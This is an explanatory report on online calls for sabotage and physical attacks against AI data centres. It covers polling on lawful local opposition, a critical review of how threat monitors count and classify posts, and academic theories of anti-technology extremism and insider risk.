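# Threats of sabotage against data centres and the risk of physical attack on AI infrastructure

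## AI data centres and the people who oppose or threaten them

A data centre is a building or campus of networked computers, together with its power, cooling and communications equipment. AI companies train and run their models in data centres, and since 2025 researchers and police have recorded online calls to burn, break or disable these sites. Since late 2025 there have also been arsons, shootings and wartime strikes against data centres, their power supply and people with links to them. Analysts disagree about how the calls relate to the attacks, who is likely to strike next and how much protection a site needs. Far more people oppose data centres lawfully, and much of the disagreement is about how to tell them from the few who might turn violent.

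### What sets an AI site apart

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the largest sites through satellite images and permits, defines an AI data centre as a group of nearby buildings that have a common owner or operator and contain hardware specialised for AI. As a rule of thumb, "nearby" means less than about 10 km apart. Most of the specialised hardware is graphics processors, or GPUs, which perform many simple calculations at once. An ordinary data centre runs websites, email and cloud storage on standard processors. The sites in Neowin's *These are the biggest AI data centers owned by Big Tech* hold hundreds of thousands of GPUs or custom chips, which are connected by very fast networks and cooled with liquid.

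They are also much bigger. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the largest operating site in November 2026 was the Anthropic-Amazon campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, with about 1,037 megawatts of capacity for its computers. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch estimates capacity from visible cooling equipment or chip counts, and reckons that its estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80% of the time, so New Carlisle's capacity could plausibly be anywhere between 740 and 1,450 megawatts. Epoch usually adds about 20% for cooling at a company like Amazon, which would bring the whole campus to roughly 1,240 megawatts at peak.

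The largest data centre campuses cost tens of billions of dollars to build, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. Fortune (2026) put the biggest US technology companies' planned capital spending for 2026 at $725 billion, the vast majority of it for data centres. Epoch AI also finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

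The size of a data centre matters because AI companies need computers both to train models and to serve them to users. To train a model, a company runs one computation on a very large number of chips for weeks or months. The chips constantly exchange results, which is a strong reason to keep them close together, so the biggest training runs end up on a few campuses. Serving a finished model, called inference, involves millions of separate requests, and any site with a copy of the model and free chips can answer any of them. If one building goes offline, an operator with redundancy (spare capacity or duplicate sites) can send the requests elsewhere, and users may notice little. A training run that fills a whole campus is much harder to move.

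Training and inference may increasingly take place in different locations. ABI Research, a consultancy, forecasts in *2026 U.S. Midterm Elections to Slow New Data Center Construction* (2026) that large training clusters will move to remote campuses with their own power plants, while inference spreads into cities and telephone exchanges. However, Epoch AI points out that a data centre can run many jobs in parallel or divide its machines among several customers, so the size of a campus is a poor guide to what its loss would interrupt.

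### What a site depends on outside its fence

The term AI infrastructure covers the data centres that train and run AI models and the power, water, network and supply links they rely on.

Most sites take their electricity from the public grid. S&P Global expected data centres of all kinds to demand 82.3 gigawatts from US utilities in 2026, up 28% on the year before. Where the grid cannot deliver quickly enough, companies increasingly build gas-fired plants on site and depend on fuel supplies instead. Many cooling systems need water, often from the same source as the surrounding town. Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026) describes a project that drew 29 million gallons over fifteen months before neighbours noticed low water pressure. Fibre-optic cables connect the machines to users and to other sites. A campus also depends on construction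 crews, electricians, maintenance firms, delivery drivers and guards, most of whom work for contractors rather than for the company whose models run there.

Much of this equipment also serves the neighbours, so an attack on a shared power line or water main would affect their homes too, including the homes of people who never wanted the data centre.

### The scale of lawful opposition

In a survey conducted from 2 to 18 March 2026, Gallup asked Americans for the first time about building AI data centres in their local area. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports that 71% were opposed, 48% strongly. Gallup took the wording from its long-running question on nuclear power stations. In the same survey, 53% opposed a local nuclear plant, and that figure has never exceeded 63% since Gallup began asking in 2001. Majorities of Republicans, Democrats and independents opposed a local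 data centre, though strong opposition was more common among Democrats (56%) than Republicans (39%).

Other polls have found different levels of opposition, partly because they worded the question differently. In October 2026, POLITICO's *Poll* (2026) asked about a data centre within three miles of the respondent's home, and half of respondents opposed it. *After Playing the Villain in the Midterms, Data Center Operators Regroup* (Clark, 2026) reports a survey in which only 27% opposed a new AI data centre "in their region" and 41% supported one. That survey deserves less weight than Gallup's as a measure of how people feel about a nearby site, because it asked about a whole region and came from Salute, a company that sells services to data centres.

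The trend is clearer than the level of opposition, because pollsters repeated their own questions. POLITICO's figure was 28% in January. Townhall's *Is America Getting Over Its Data Center Panic?* (2026) summarises a series by the news outlet Heatmap and the pollster Embold, in which opposition rose from 42% in September 2025 to 75% in August 2026, then slipped to 71% in October. Fortune cites an advisory firm's finding that only 8% of opponents live near an existing site.

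Newspapers usually take their figures on organised opposition from Data Center Watch, which describes itself as nonpartisan. Data Center Watch is a project of 10a Labs, an AI security firm, and sells the full versions of its reports. Gizmodo's *75 Data Center Projects Were Disrupted in the First Quarter of 2026* (2026) notes that the firm's work includes red-teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses). Data Center Watch's first count, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, found 142 activist groups in 24 states. The number was 396 by the end of 2025 and 833 by the end of March 2026, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Inside the Box* (2026). It then nearly stopped growing. Tom's Hardware gives 843 groups for the second quarter, in every state except Hawaii.

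The recorded number of groups doubled in three months and then stopped growing, which is odd and may partly reflect how hard the researchers were looking. Another tracker, cited in Mother Jones' *Voters near data centers are ditching the GOP in droves* (2026), lists only 268 groups in 37 states, with more than 300,000 people in total. There is no agreed test for when a Facebook page counts as a group.

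Project counts also depend on what they include. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) lists at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed in the first quarter of 2026. The second-quarter figures were 45 projects and $68 billion. In the organisation's first report, delays made up $46 billion of the $64 billion total. The research firm Relae counts only projects that community pushback stopped altogether. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports that Relae counted 16 in the third quarter, up from seven a year earlier. Local governments stopped 11 of the 16 through formal denials or zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five.

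### What opponents object to, and how they go about it

When Gallup asked opponents of data centres for their reasons in April, half mentioned the resources the centres consume, with water and energy at 18% each. Another 16% named pollution, including noise. About one in five worried about the quality of local life, such as traffic or the loss of land for other uses, and a similar share worried about money, mainly higher utility bills. The few remaining objections were mostly to AI itself, and these are relevant to whether AI is creating a new motive for violence.

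Opponents complain about bills because, when a utility has to build new lines and power stations for one enormous customer, many pricing rules spread the cost over everybody's electricity bill. This complaint has mainstream support. In July 2026 a committee of the US House of Representatives voted 52 to 0 for a bill that would make large data centres pay for their own grid upgrades, according to Jefferson Public Radio. Noise comes from cooling systems and, increasingly, from gas turbines on the site. Companies dispute the complaint about water. OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman says that 38,000 ChatGPT queries use as much water as growing one almond. He may be right, but a town with one small aquifer may still have reason to worry. Mother Jones notes that data centres provide few jobs for the size of the investment, yet 55% of the supporters in Gallup's survey gave jobs as a reason to want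 one.

Opponents mostly work through local government. In February 2026, more than 300 people came to a council meeting in New Brunswick, New Jersey, held in a room for 80. The council voted unanimously to remove data centres from the plan for the site, less than two weeks after the project became public. *How Data Center Organizers Do Their Work, and Where It Goes Next* (Totoni, Gustafson and Jackson, 2026) draws on interviews with 25 participants, many of whom had never before tried to influence local government. The participants recorded meetings, requested public documents, coordinated in Signal chats and got their neighbours to attend hearings. One of the paper's three authors is a community organiser. The interviews don't support some energy commentators' suspicion that national environmental funders are behind groups that look spontaneous, though 25 interviews are too few to settle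 the question for the whole country.

These methods work. On 3 November 2026 voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres and, according to The Straits Times' *The great data centre slowdown has begun*, voted against the data centres in all but one. ABI Research counts more than 500 counties and municipalities that restricted or banned data centres in 2026. Abroad, NPR's *How the movement against data centers has gone global* (2026) describes two days of coordinated protest in 15 European countries and a Spanish court case that activists raised the money for in a week.

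Seven in ten adults oppose data centres, so the police can learn almost nothing about whether someone is dangerous from their opposition alone. They need to look at what the person says and does.

### From criticism to attack

Opposition to AI data centres ranges from letters to the editor to arson, and it helps to divide it into seven levels. All the examples below are invented.

| Rung | Meaning | Example |
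|---|---|---|
| Criticism | Speech or writing against a project or the industry | A resident writes to her local paper that the planned campus will raise her electricity bill. |
| Protest | Lawful public action with others | Two hundred people stand with placards outside the council meeting that will decide on the permit. |
| Civil disobedience | Open, non-violent lawbreaking for a cause | Six people sit down across the site's access road and stay until the police arrest them. |
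| Praise of violence | Approval of violence, or a wish for it, without any step towards it | After a fire at a data centre abroad, a man posts that he hopes they all burn. |
| Threat | A statement that the speaker intends harm | A man emails a councillor that he will burn the site down if she votes for it. |
| Planning | Conduct that moves towards an attack | A man settles on one campus, watches it on several nights and begins to acquire the means to start a fire. |
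| Attack | Violence against property or people | A man sets fire to a half-finished building on the campus. |

The rungs rank acts by seriousness, but people do not usually progress from one to the next. Almost everyone who criticises a data centre stops at criticism or protest. A person can also plan an attack without ever having threatened anyone, so an analyst who watches only for threats will miss that person.

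Some of the boundaries are hard to draw in practice. Civil disobedience becomes sabotage, which is deliberate damage to property or equipment meant to stop it working, when protesters blocking an access road start breaking machinery. A post saying "someone should torch that place" specifies neither a time nor an attacker, so it probably counts as praise of violence, a form of advocacy that US law largely protects. But a councillor who finds it under a photograph of her house may reasonably read it as a threat. Courts and threat assessors have their own tests for such cases.

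### Who might attack, and four views of the danger

Discussions of the risk cover five kinds of actor. A resident has a grievance about a particular site and nearly always stays within the law. A lone attacker plans and acts without direction from any organisation, though he may have taken his ideas from one. A clandestine cell is a small group that conceals its members and may claim its attacks under a collective name. An insider is an employee or contractor with legitimate access to the site or its systems. A state can act through its armed forces, or through intelligence services and the people they hire.

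Observers disagree about the danger these actors pose. Some treat online calls for sabotage as an early warning. The Soufan Center's *A Year of Monitoring* (2026) leans towards this view, but finds that explicit and credible threats make up only a fraction of what opponents post. Others think the fears and losses that people connect with AI are creating a new motive for political violence. Critics of the police response argue that officers are mistaking lawful opposition for extremism, and that this mistake is itself harmful. A fourth group thinks hostile states matter more than any lone attacker, because a government can use far greater force against a data centre and its power supply.

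## The view that online calls for sabotage are an early warning

Most of the people who hold this view monitor extremists for a living. The Soufan Center, a research group that tracks political violence, has published three briefs on online hostility towards data centres. SITE Intelligence Group, a private firm that Rita Katz founded, sends bulletins about online threats to law-enforcement customers. Both argue, roughly, that an attempt becomes more likely as more people call for sabotage and more of their readers applaud, and that anyone who follows the posts has some time to prepare, though neither group treats every angry post as a plan.

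People who hold this view have a good reason to look online. Counter-terrorism agencies usually look for organisations, flows of money or loyalty to a known ideology. The Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* points out that an attack on a data centre may involve none of these. The attacker could be a resident angry about a planning decision, or a worker who thinks automation cost him his job. Such a person has no organisation to infiltrate and no backers to trace, so his posts may be among the few signs he gives beforehand.

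### Three briefs in nine months

The first warning came in The Soufan Center's *As Data Centers Proliferate, Anti-AI Resistance Has the Potential to Turn Violent* (November 2025). The Center's analysts surveyed online comments about new data centres and found that threats to sabotage the sites had proliferated over the previous year. Calls to destroy the centres before they destroyed people's livelihoods were among the most common themes. The tone was anti-corporate, and posters often named chief executives and mentioned their wealth. They directed much of the abuse at Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk.

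Some of the people calling for violence borrowed from accelerationism (the belief that violence should be used to hasten the collapse of society) or from eco-extremism, and some had personal grievances. The Center gave no counts. The closest precedent it cited was in Kathmandu, Nepal, where demonstrators set fire to a data centre and disrupted internet access across the country, though that site did not run AI. The Center warned that the online threats might soon "materialize offline".

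The Soufan Center's *Violent Threats and Data Center Resistance Accelerate* (2026) appeared in May, a month after attacks on the homes of an Indianapolis councillor and OpenAI's chief executive. Sabotage of planned or working data centres was still the most frequent threat online, but the analysts also saw more direct threats against people, including policymakers and anyone posters blamed for advancing AI. Some of the most menacing posts concerned local decisions on particular projects. The number of violent comments was small but growing.

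To explain why local officials were receiving threats, the Center cited *Beyond Misuse*, a 2026 study by Yannick Veilleux-Lepage. He argues that as technology executives improve their security, angry people will turn to easier targets, such as a councillor with no bodyguard who voted for the local project. The Center believed its own survey already showed this happening. The idea is plausible, but the survey is weak evidence for it. If attention were shifting from executives to councillors, threats against executives should level off or fall while threats against councillors rise, and the Center did not report separate trends for the two groups.

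The July brief, *A Year of Monitoring*, contains the fullest description of the data. From July 2025 to July 2026, researchers at The Soufan Center collected posts about data centres, primarily from X and Reddit. They gathered some by hand and scraped others with a program that downloaded posts matching a Boolean query, which is a set of keywords joined by AND, OR and NOT. They wanted to chart both ordinary opposition to data centres and explicit threats, and did not try to cover the wider argument about AI.

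The Center found a high volume of posts throughout the year, with a surge from April 2026 that raised the usual level. Most of the peaks followed news stories. In late May, for example, many people were posting about a Meta data centre in Georgia. Residents blamed its construction for contaminating their water. On 18 May the progressive newsroom More Perfect Union had taken Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to meet them for a video, which went viral. Days later she brought a jar of brown water to a congressional hearing. Other clusters of posts concerned a Kentucky farming family who turned down $26 million for part of their land, and a Georgia family who faced the forced sale of their home to make way for a power line. The Center thinks each new story now sets off much more secondary comment and outrage than a similar story did earlier in the year.

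Threats were much rarer than ordinary complaints, and they came in short bursts. Over the year the researchers identified "hundreds" of posts and comments with threatening language, from harassment and intimidation to direct threats of violence. Direct threats more often targeted infrastructure than people. A small minority of posts threatened council members, planning commissions or the companies building the sites.

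Many of the less direct threats had only a general, symbolic target. People wrote about fire or killing, but named "a data center" or "everyone involved" rather than a particular place or person. The Center takes this vagueness to indicate rhetoric. It takes a similar view of the pictures of fire, guillotines and bombs that people posted under announcements of new projects, because those people gave no clear sign of intent.

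### How much the counts can support

"Hundreds" could mean anything from 200 to 999 posts, or between 4 and 19 a week. That is very few for platforms as large as X and Reddit, and the count includes harassment and rhetoric as well as direct threats.

The Center has not published the total number of posts it collected, so nobody else can calculate what share were threatening. Five hundred threatening posts would be one in 40 in a collection of 20,000, but one in 4,000 in a collection of 2 million. The Center's statement that threats are a "fraction" of the opposition would be true in either case. Nobody can tell from the count how many people made threats either, since one user can write fifty posts.

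The missing total matters even more for the claim that threats are growing. Suppose that ordinary posts about data centres and threatening posts both triple in a year. A site's security manager may reasonably worry about the extra threats, but the opposition is no more violent in character than before. We would need the threatening share of posts for each month to tell whether opponents are becoming more violent. The Center said in May that the *number* of violent comments was growing, which could happen even if their share stayed flat or fell.

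The three briefs also cover different material, so they shouldn't be read as a single rising trend, though each may be accurate. In November the analysts looked at comments on the construction of new data centres and described threats as proliferating. In May they looked at anti-AI content more broadly and described threats as growing. In July they looked at a year of posts about data centres and described threats as coming in bursts that dissipated.

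Researchers also have to decide what counts as a threat. Jennifer Zink, the treasurer of Saline Township, Michigan, resigned in May, citing death threats. According to the Miami Herald, these included a wish that board members would die of Lyme disease. Zink understandably found this frightening, but a person who hopes an official will catch a disease has not said that he will do anything to her. One researcher might classify the message as a threat and another as harassment. Online posts are often harder to classify because some posters deliberately disguise what they mean.

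Researchers normally deal with this by writing down their rules and having two people code the same posts independently. They then report how well the two agreed, often with a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of posts on which the coders agreed, and p_e is the share on which they would have agreed by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Correcting for chance is important when threats are rare. If two coders each label 1% of posts as threats at random, they will agree on about 98% of posts because both call nearly everything harmless, but their kappa will be 0.

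The Soufan Center has published neither its coding rules nor any measure of agreement between coders. Its analysts may be very good at distinguishing credible threats from rhetoric, but outsiders cannot check this. The distinction matters because, without it, one reader could dismiss all of the several hundred posts as jokes and another could treat every one as a danger.

Other monitors have published more. For *Antisemitism Across the Extremes*, analysts at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue used language models to find antisemitic posts in violent extremist communities. They reported a dataset of over 150,000 posts and an average F1 score of 0.84, out of a maximum of 1. The F1 score combines precision (the share of flagged posts that belong in the category) with recall (the share of relevant posts that the classifier found). A classifier that scores 0.84 still makes many mistakes, but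 the score gives readers some idea how many. The Soufan Center's briefs are short pieces for a general audience, so nobody expects a full methods section, but the center could still publish the total.

### Who is missing from the data

A low count of threats on X and Reddit would not show that organised attackers were inactive, because people also discuss data centres elsewhere. Many local organisers talk in Signal chats, which a scraper cannot reach. The man accused of attacking the home of OpenAI's chief executive had been a regular on the Discord server of a group that wants to pause AI development and has disowned the attack. Clandestine cells may use other channels. Mauro Lubrano (2026), the author of a book on anti-technology extremism, describes an anarchist cell that set fire to a data centre construction site in France in November 2025 and then issued a communiqué. A group like that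 has little reason to announce its plans on Reddit.

A high count would not show that people living near a data centre were turning violent, either. The Center doesn't break down its posters by location, and someone who writes that a data centre should burn may live far from any. Some posts may also be insincere. 404 Media's *AI Grifters Are Making Anti Data Center Slop With AI* describes people who use AI to produce content against data centres, so the number of posts can grow even if the number of angry people does not.

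The choice of keywords also affects the results. The Center acknowledges this when it says that, "with the Boolean query used", opposition revolved mainly around energy and water. If the query paired "data center" with words such as "electricity" and "water", those subjects would have ranked highest whatever else people were saying. The Center has not published the query, so its ranking of complaints is best treated as provisional. Gallup's survey is a better guide to opponents' concerns because its interviewers asked about them.

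A keyword search can also miss threats that are pictures or that avoid the expected words. The researchers' manual collection will have caught some of these, but people who search by hand find more when they search harder. The number of threats found could therefore rise partly because the researchers became more interested in them.

The July data are also limited because they cover only data centres, not AI in general. The Soufan Center itself reports that the suspect in the attack on the OpenAI chief's home moved from an interest in AI safety to a belief that AI threatened humanity's existence, and then to praise of martyrdom. On this account, local concerns such as water supply did not motivate him. A search for posts about data centres could easily miss someone like him, even though the same hostility might one day lead such a person to target one.

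### Whether the warning comes early

Online posts can serve as an early warning only if they change before the violence does, which is hard to show when the volume of posts follows the news. The surge in the July data began in April 2026, the same month as the two attacks, and some of it may have been people talking about them. Weekly figures would show whether the rise began before the first attack on 6 April, but the Center has published only a description of the trend. The surge was also in posts of every kind about data centres, and the Center does not report that threats rose to a new level and stayed there.

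The November brief has a better claim to be an early warning. The Center deserves some credit for publishing it five months before the April attacks, when, as the Center noted, discussions of national security and AI centred on competition with China and sabotage by hostile states. However, the brief gave no probability, place or date, and it mainly warned of sabotage against infrastructure, whereas the April attacks were on people's homes. Such a general warning is unlikely to be proved wrong, but it is also hard for the manager of any particular site to act on.

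In May the Center made a more specific prediction. It expected local elections to become a key battleground for peaceful opposition, and thought they could also become a "pressure cooker" for violence against candidates who supported data centres. Researchers could test this by comparing threats against candidates before and after campaigns began, in places with and without a disputed project. The July data end well before the November elections, so they cannot settle the question or show whether online hostility eased in October, when one series of polls recorded a small fall in opposition.

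The Center believes that stories about brown water and lost homes have the greatest potential to radicalise people, because they are much more visceral than an argument about the electricity grid. The stories attract attention, but most people who share a video of dirty tap water are upset about the water. To show that such stories radicalise anyone, researchers would have to follow individual users over time and check whether those who shared them went on to make threats more often than similar users who did not. The three briefs include no such analysis.

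### What monitors can learn from trolling

Katz told the magazine WIRED that even trolling remarks "have an informative value" when they reveal the mood in communities with links to real-world harm. Her comments appear in The New American's *Feds Targeting “Anti-Tech Extremism” as AI Backlash Spreads*, an article that strongly opposes both data centres and the monitoring. She also said that SITE had seen "a notable spike" in online threats advocating sabotage against data centres, but the article gives no figures.

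SITE was watching such communities well before the Soufan Center's first brief. In January 2025 it circulated bulletins about a "neo-Luddite" Discord server, named after the English textile workers who broke machines in the early 1800s. The New American reported allegations that conversations there turned violent and that one user called for attacks on technology executives and power plants.

In a community like that, Katz is probably right. If some members of a forum have already committed violence, the other members' jokes are worth reading because they show which targets the members consider acceptable and whether anybody objects. Applause after an attack can be informative for the same reason. The Soufan Center found a "limited but notable" volume of support for the suspect in the attack on the OpenAI chief's home, though far less than there had been for the killer of UnitedHealthcare's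 chief executive in December 2024. Even if most of the supporters in both cases were joking, the difference in volume is useful to know. The comparison is rough, since the UnitedHealthcare executive was killed and the OpenAI chief was unhurt.

But Katz's argument depends on a link to real-world harm, which most people who post about data centres do not have. X and Reddit as a whole are not violent communities. SITE itself does not seem to have applied this condition. It flagged a More Perfect Union video about the effects of a Meta data centre on its neighbours in Georgia, apparently part of the same story that caused the peak in May. WIRED's reporter found nothing in the video that advocated violence against property or people. The Soufan Center classed that story as mainstream opposition, which is surely correct.

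Spencer Reynolds, a lawyer at the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, objects that firms like SITE are trying to extract intelligence from anonymous posters whose talk is full of in-jokes, slang and vagueness. Katz's argument has another problem even if analysts understand every joke. If serious threats and jokes about threats are both evidence of danger, it's unclear what a harmless forum would look like, and a warning that can only go up is not much use. Monitors could meet this objection by stating in advance what change in a community's mood would lead them to lower their assessment.

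The Counter Extremism Project argues that analysts cannot automatically treat hostile comments as planning, but that dismissing them all as empty talk would also be risky. How good the evidence needs to be depends on how it will be used. A false alarm does almost no harm if a data centre operator responds to a burst of threats by reminding its guards whom to call, but a mistake is much more serious if the police open a file on a resident because of a sarcastic post.

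Publicising online calls for sabotage can also do harm. A February 2023 report on an online call for a "National Day of Hate", listed among the Rutgers Miller Center's publications, cautioned against amplifying such extremist content. It advised weighing the volume and credibility of threats before issuing a public alert, because an alert can itself raise the level of threat. The same applies to a handful of Reddit posts about burning data centres, which a warning may bring to far more readers.

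Threats can also do harm when no attack follows. Zink gave up her post in Saline Township because of threats, and it would not have helped her if an analyst had correctly said that the people making them were bluffing. Monitors who notice a campaign of abuse against a small-town board can help its members without predicting whether an attack will follow.

Online calls for sabotage are not enough to forecast an attack on a particular site. In a report on such posts, one fusion centre, a regional office where police and federal agencies pool intelligence, warned of possible threats to AI data centres around Philadelphia. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the centre's analysts had "medium confidence" in the potential for such threats but acknowledged "a lack of specific information on plans" to target any particular facility nearby.

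## The view that AI is creating a new motive for political violence

Some researchers think AI is giving people new reasons for political violence. Mauro Lubrano, of the University of Bath, and Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, of the Royal Military College of Canada, have done the most to develop this view. Lubrano studies extremists who want to destroy modern technology as a whole, and Veilleux-Lepage has extended Lubrano's ideas to AI in particular. They agree on a good deal, but Lubrano's theory mostly describes committed ideologues, while Veilleux-Lepage's also covers people with no ideology.

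### Lubrano's account of anti-technology extremism

Lubrano's *Stop the Machines* (2025) sorts two centuries of resistance to technology into three kinds of grievance. A material grievance is about making a living, as when a translator loses her clients to a chatbot. An ontological grievance is about what it means to be human. Someone with a secure job may still feel that machines have cut him off from nature and other people, or have taken over decisions that used to be his. An existential grievance is the fear that technology will eventually destroy humanity.

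Most people with these grievances never consider violence. Lubrano attributes the violence to people with the existential grievance who have given up on regulating technology and want to eradicate it. They see technology as one connected system, a "megamachine" in which human beings have become parts. Someone who believes this has little reason to ask for a safer AI model or a quieter cooling system, because every part helps keep the others running. According to Lubrano, these extremists also believe that they are defending nature or humanity, that a catastrophe is close, and that individuals and small cells should hasten the collapse without waiting for leaders.

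These beliefs appear in movements that otherwise have little in common. Insurrectionary anarchists think a technological elite is building a "prison-society". Eco-extremists side with wild nature against civilised humans, while eco-fascists think technology breaks a supposed bond between a race and its land.

Lubrano (2026) argues in *A Silent Escalation* that AI has become a focus for such people because it touches all three kinds of grievance and is the most recognisable symbol of the current wave of technology.

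He also describes two tracks of violence. Extremists attack infrastructure because they think the megamachine will collapse if it loses enough of its essential parts. They attack people mainly to set an example, since a company can replace a dead executive. Lubrano (2026), in *War Against Technology*, connects this motive with the old anarchist idea of "propaganda of the deed". The suspect in the attack on the home of OpenAI's chief executive allegedly wrote that he had to lead by example if he was going to ask others to kill.

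The target alone is not enough to identify which track an attacker is on. Lubrano discusses a 2025 campaign against Tesla dealerships among attacks on people, because it targeted a particular individual's interests. Someone who burns a data centre might hope to bring down industrial civilisation, publicise a cause, or just stop that one data centre.

### How a grievance finds a target

Veilleux-Lepage asks whether AI is producing the conditions in which people turn to violence, even if the attackers never use AI. Most research on AI and terrorism is about how terrorists might use it.

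He groups AI grievances into three domains. The economic domain covers lost jobs and status, the concentration of wealth, and the water and electricity costs that fall on communities near data centres. The domain of state and institutional power covers governments that fail to regulate AI or use it for surveillance and war. He puts the fear of human extinction here too, because people with this fear often think institutions are too slow to prevent it. The third domain, social and personal life, includes loneliness, loss of identity and direct injuries, such as a suicide that a family blames on a chatbot.

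In his view, the three share an accountability gap, in which AI contributes to a serious harm but no identifiable person decided to cause it. He expects people in this position to look for someone or something else to blame.

In an invented example, a state agency uses an AI system to screen disability claims, and the system rejects a man's claim. The clerk can't explain the score or change it. The agency says the software company set the threshold, and the company says it followed the agency's contract. The engineers who trained the model have never heard of him. His appeal will take nine months, and he falls behind on his rent while he waits.

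A company is building a data centre across the county, and a councillor he has seen on the local news voted for it. The data centre may never process a benefits claim, and the councillor had nothing to do with the agency's decision. But he can drive past the building, and he knows the councillor's name. If he comes to see both as part of "AI", he has targets for his anger. He is still far more likely to speak at a council meeting than to hurt anyone. On Veilleux-Lepage's account, violence becomes more likely if he also concludes that appeals, elections and protests cannot help him.

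Veilleux-Lepage thinks this conclusion is more common because of what he calls the tempo problem. An agency can adopt a new AI system in months, while courts and legislatures may take years to give people a remedy.

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that people shift blame from an untraceable decision to a visible substitute. Veilleux-Lepage himself draws on research that found people mobilise more readily when they can name someone responsible, so a harm with no obvious culprit might leave most people resigned rather than violent. He gives historical examples of blame shifting to a substitute, but no way to tell when it will happen.

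The two attacks of April 2026 are not clear examples of violence caused by an accountability gap either. *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?* (McCabe, 2026), published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, examines both. The Indianapolis councillor had publicly backed the local data centre, according to the Brazilian magazine Exame's account of the study, *O sentimento anti-IA pode se tornar uma nova fonte de terrorismo?* (2026). The suspect in the OpenAI case carried a document that named AI executives and investors and called for their murder. Both attackers seem to have believed they knew exactly who was responsible, so their actions can be explained without an accountability gap.

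### The displaced worker and the disenchanted researcher

Veilleux-Lepage treats insiders separately, because the security that keeps outsiders away does not stop them. He describes two profiles.

The displaced worker has lost his job to automation, or expects to. He may also have lost status, since a machine that does his work in seconds can make a skill he spent years learning look worthless. Veilleux-Lepage compares him with a California warehouse worker whom federal prosecutors accuse of setting fire to his workplace in April 2026. That man complained about his pay and did not mention AI. His case illustrates how much damage an angry employee can do, but it is not evidence that AI makes employees angrier.

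The disenchanted researcher has helped build AI systems and comes to believe that they will cause a catastrophe. Veilleux-Lepage expects this researcher to suffer moral injury, the distress of having taken part in something they now think is deeply wrong. Edward Snowden and Chelsea Manning leaked US government secrets after losing faith in official channels. Veilleux-Lepage suggests that an AI researcher might choose sabotage instead, because a leak helps only if institutions have time to respond, and the researcher thinks they don't.

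There is no documented case of an AI researcher committing or planning political violence, as Veilleux-Lepage acknowledges. Several senior figures have resigned over safety instead. His reasoning also overlooks that a researcher who thinks disclosure would come too late would still have to believe sabotage would work before attempting it, even though rival companies would carry on and the damaged company might have other sites.

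Counterterrorism agencies would probably miss both profiles, since neither person needs ties to an extremist group. Officials would usually treat the worker's case as a labour dispute or workplace violence. The researcher might read nothing more radical than published papers on AI safety.

This problem would be hard to fix without causing a new one, because many researchers who would never harm anyone read the same papers and raise the same worries with their managers. A company that screened its staff for this profile would mostly find potential whistleblowers.

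### Why so few aggrieved people act

Veilleux-Lepage acknowledges that his framework is theoretical. He built it from historical comparisons and a few early cases, and has not tested it on a representative dataset. He does not claim to predict how much violence there will be or when. His cases come mainly from North America and Western Europe, so the framework may not apply in China, India or the Gulf states.

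He also raises probably the most serious objection to this view, which is that hundreds of millions of people have the worries he describes but only a handful have allegedly attacked anyone because of them. In Gallup's survey, 48% of Americans strongly opposed a local data centre, which would be roughly 130 million adults. Even if both April attackers were in this group, that would be about one attacker for every 65 million people. A theory that explains violence by grievance seems to predict far more violence than there has been.

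He replies that grievance is necessary for this kind of violence but not sufficient. Other processes, which psychologists have studied for decades, take a very small number of people from a radical opinion to a radical act. This is a reasonable answer, but it makes the theory less useful. About half of the population meets the condition, so the theory cannot be used to identify future attackers. The three domains of work, government and private life are also so broad that almost any attacker's complaint would fit one of them.

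The claim about closed channels is easier to test. If Veilleux-Lepage is right, threats and violence should be more common where officials approve a project over strong objections than where opponents win. Indianapolis fits this prediction, since Exame reports that a city commission had approved rezoning for the data centre five days before the shooting. But it is one case, and other boards have approved unpopular projects without a shooting. Researchers would need to compare many projects with similar levels of opposition and different outcomes.

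People who fear human extinction from AI have fewer ways to act locally, because town councils don't decide whether companies train new models. The experts cited by Combs (2026), in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say*, think that describing AI as inevitable can make people feel desperate. Low trust in government and AI companies may make this worse. Abrams (2026), in *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy*, cites polls in which 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly and 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about it.

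Surveys give the theory only modest support. *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026), published by GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, quotes a study that found a "robust association" between fear of technology and support for political violence among US adults. Fear of technology might make people more accepting of violence, or people who distrust institutions in general might be more likely to hold both attitudes.

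UC Davis Health's *Survey shows little shift in Americans’ views on political violence* (2026) reports that, in a poll of more than 8,000 American adults, support for political violence and willingness to take part in it stayed largely stable from mid-2024 to mid-2025, though slightly more people thought it justified in at least some circumstances. This is weak evidence against the view that AI is creating a new motive for violence, because the data end well before the April attacks and the 2026 surge in opposition to data centres. A national survey would also miss a change that affected only a few dozen people.

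Even approval of violence is a poor predictor of who will commit it. Fewer than 1% of Americans endorse acts such as partisan murder, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Americans reject political violence, but see it as an imminent threat* (2025). Half of 1% of American adults would be more than a million people, almost none of whom will ever attack anyone.

### A new ideology or an old one with a new target

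Researchers disagree about whether anti-technology extremism is a category of its own. Abrams, a research fellow at George Washington University's Program on Extremism, argues that AI is turning it into "a distinct worldview" that can lead to violence on its own. Her later article for GNET gives older movements a larger role. It describes one form of anti-technology extremism in which the attacker's whole aim is to destroy technology, or one type of it such as AI, and another in which hostility to technology is only one element of an existing movement.

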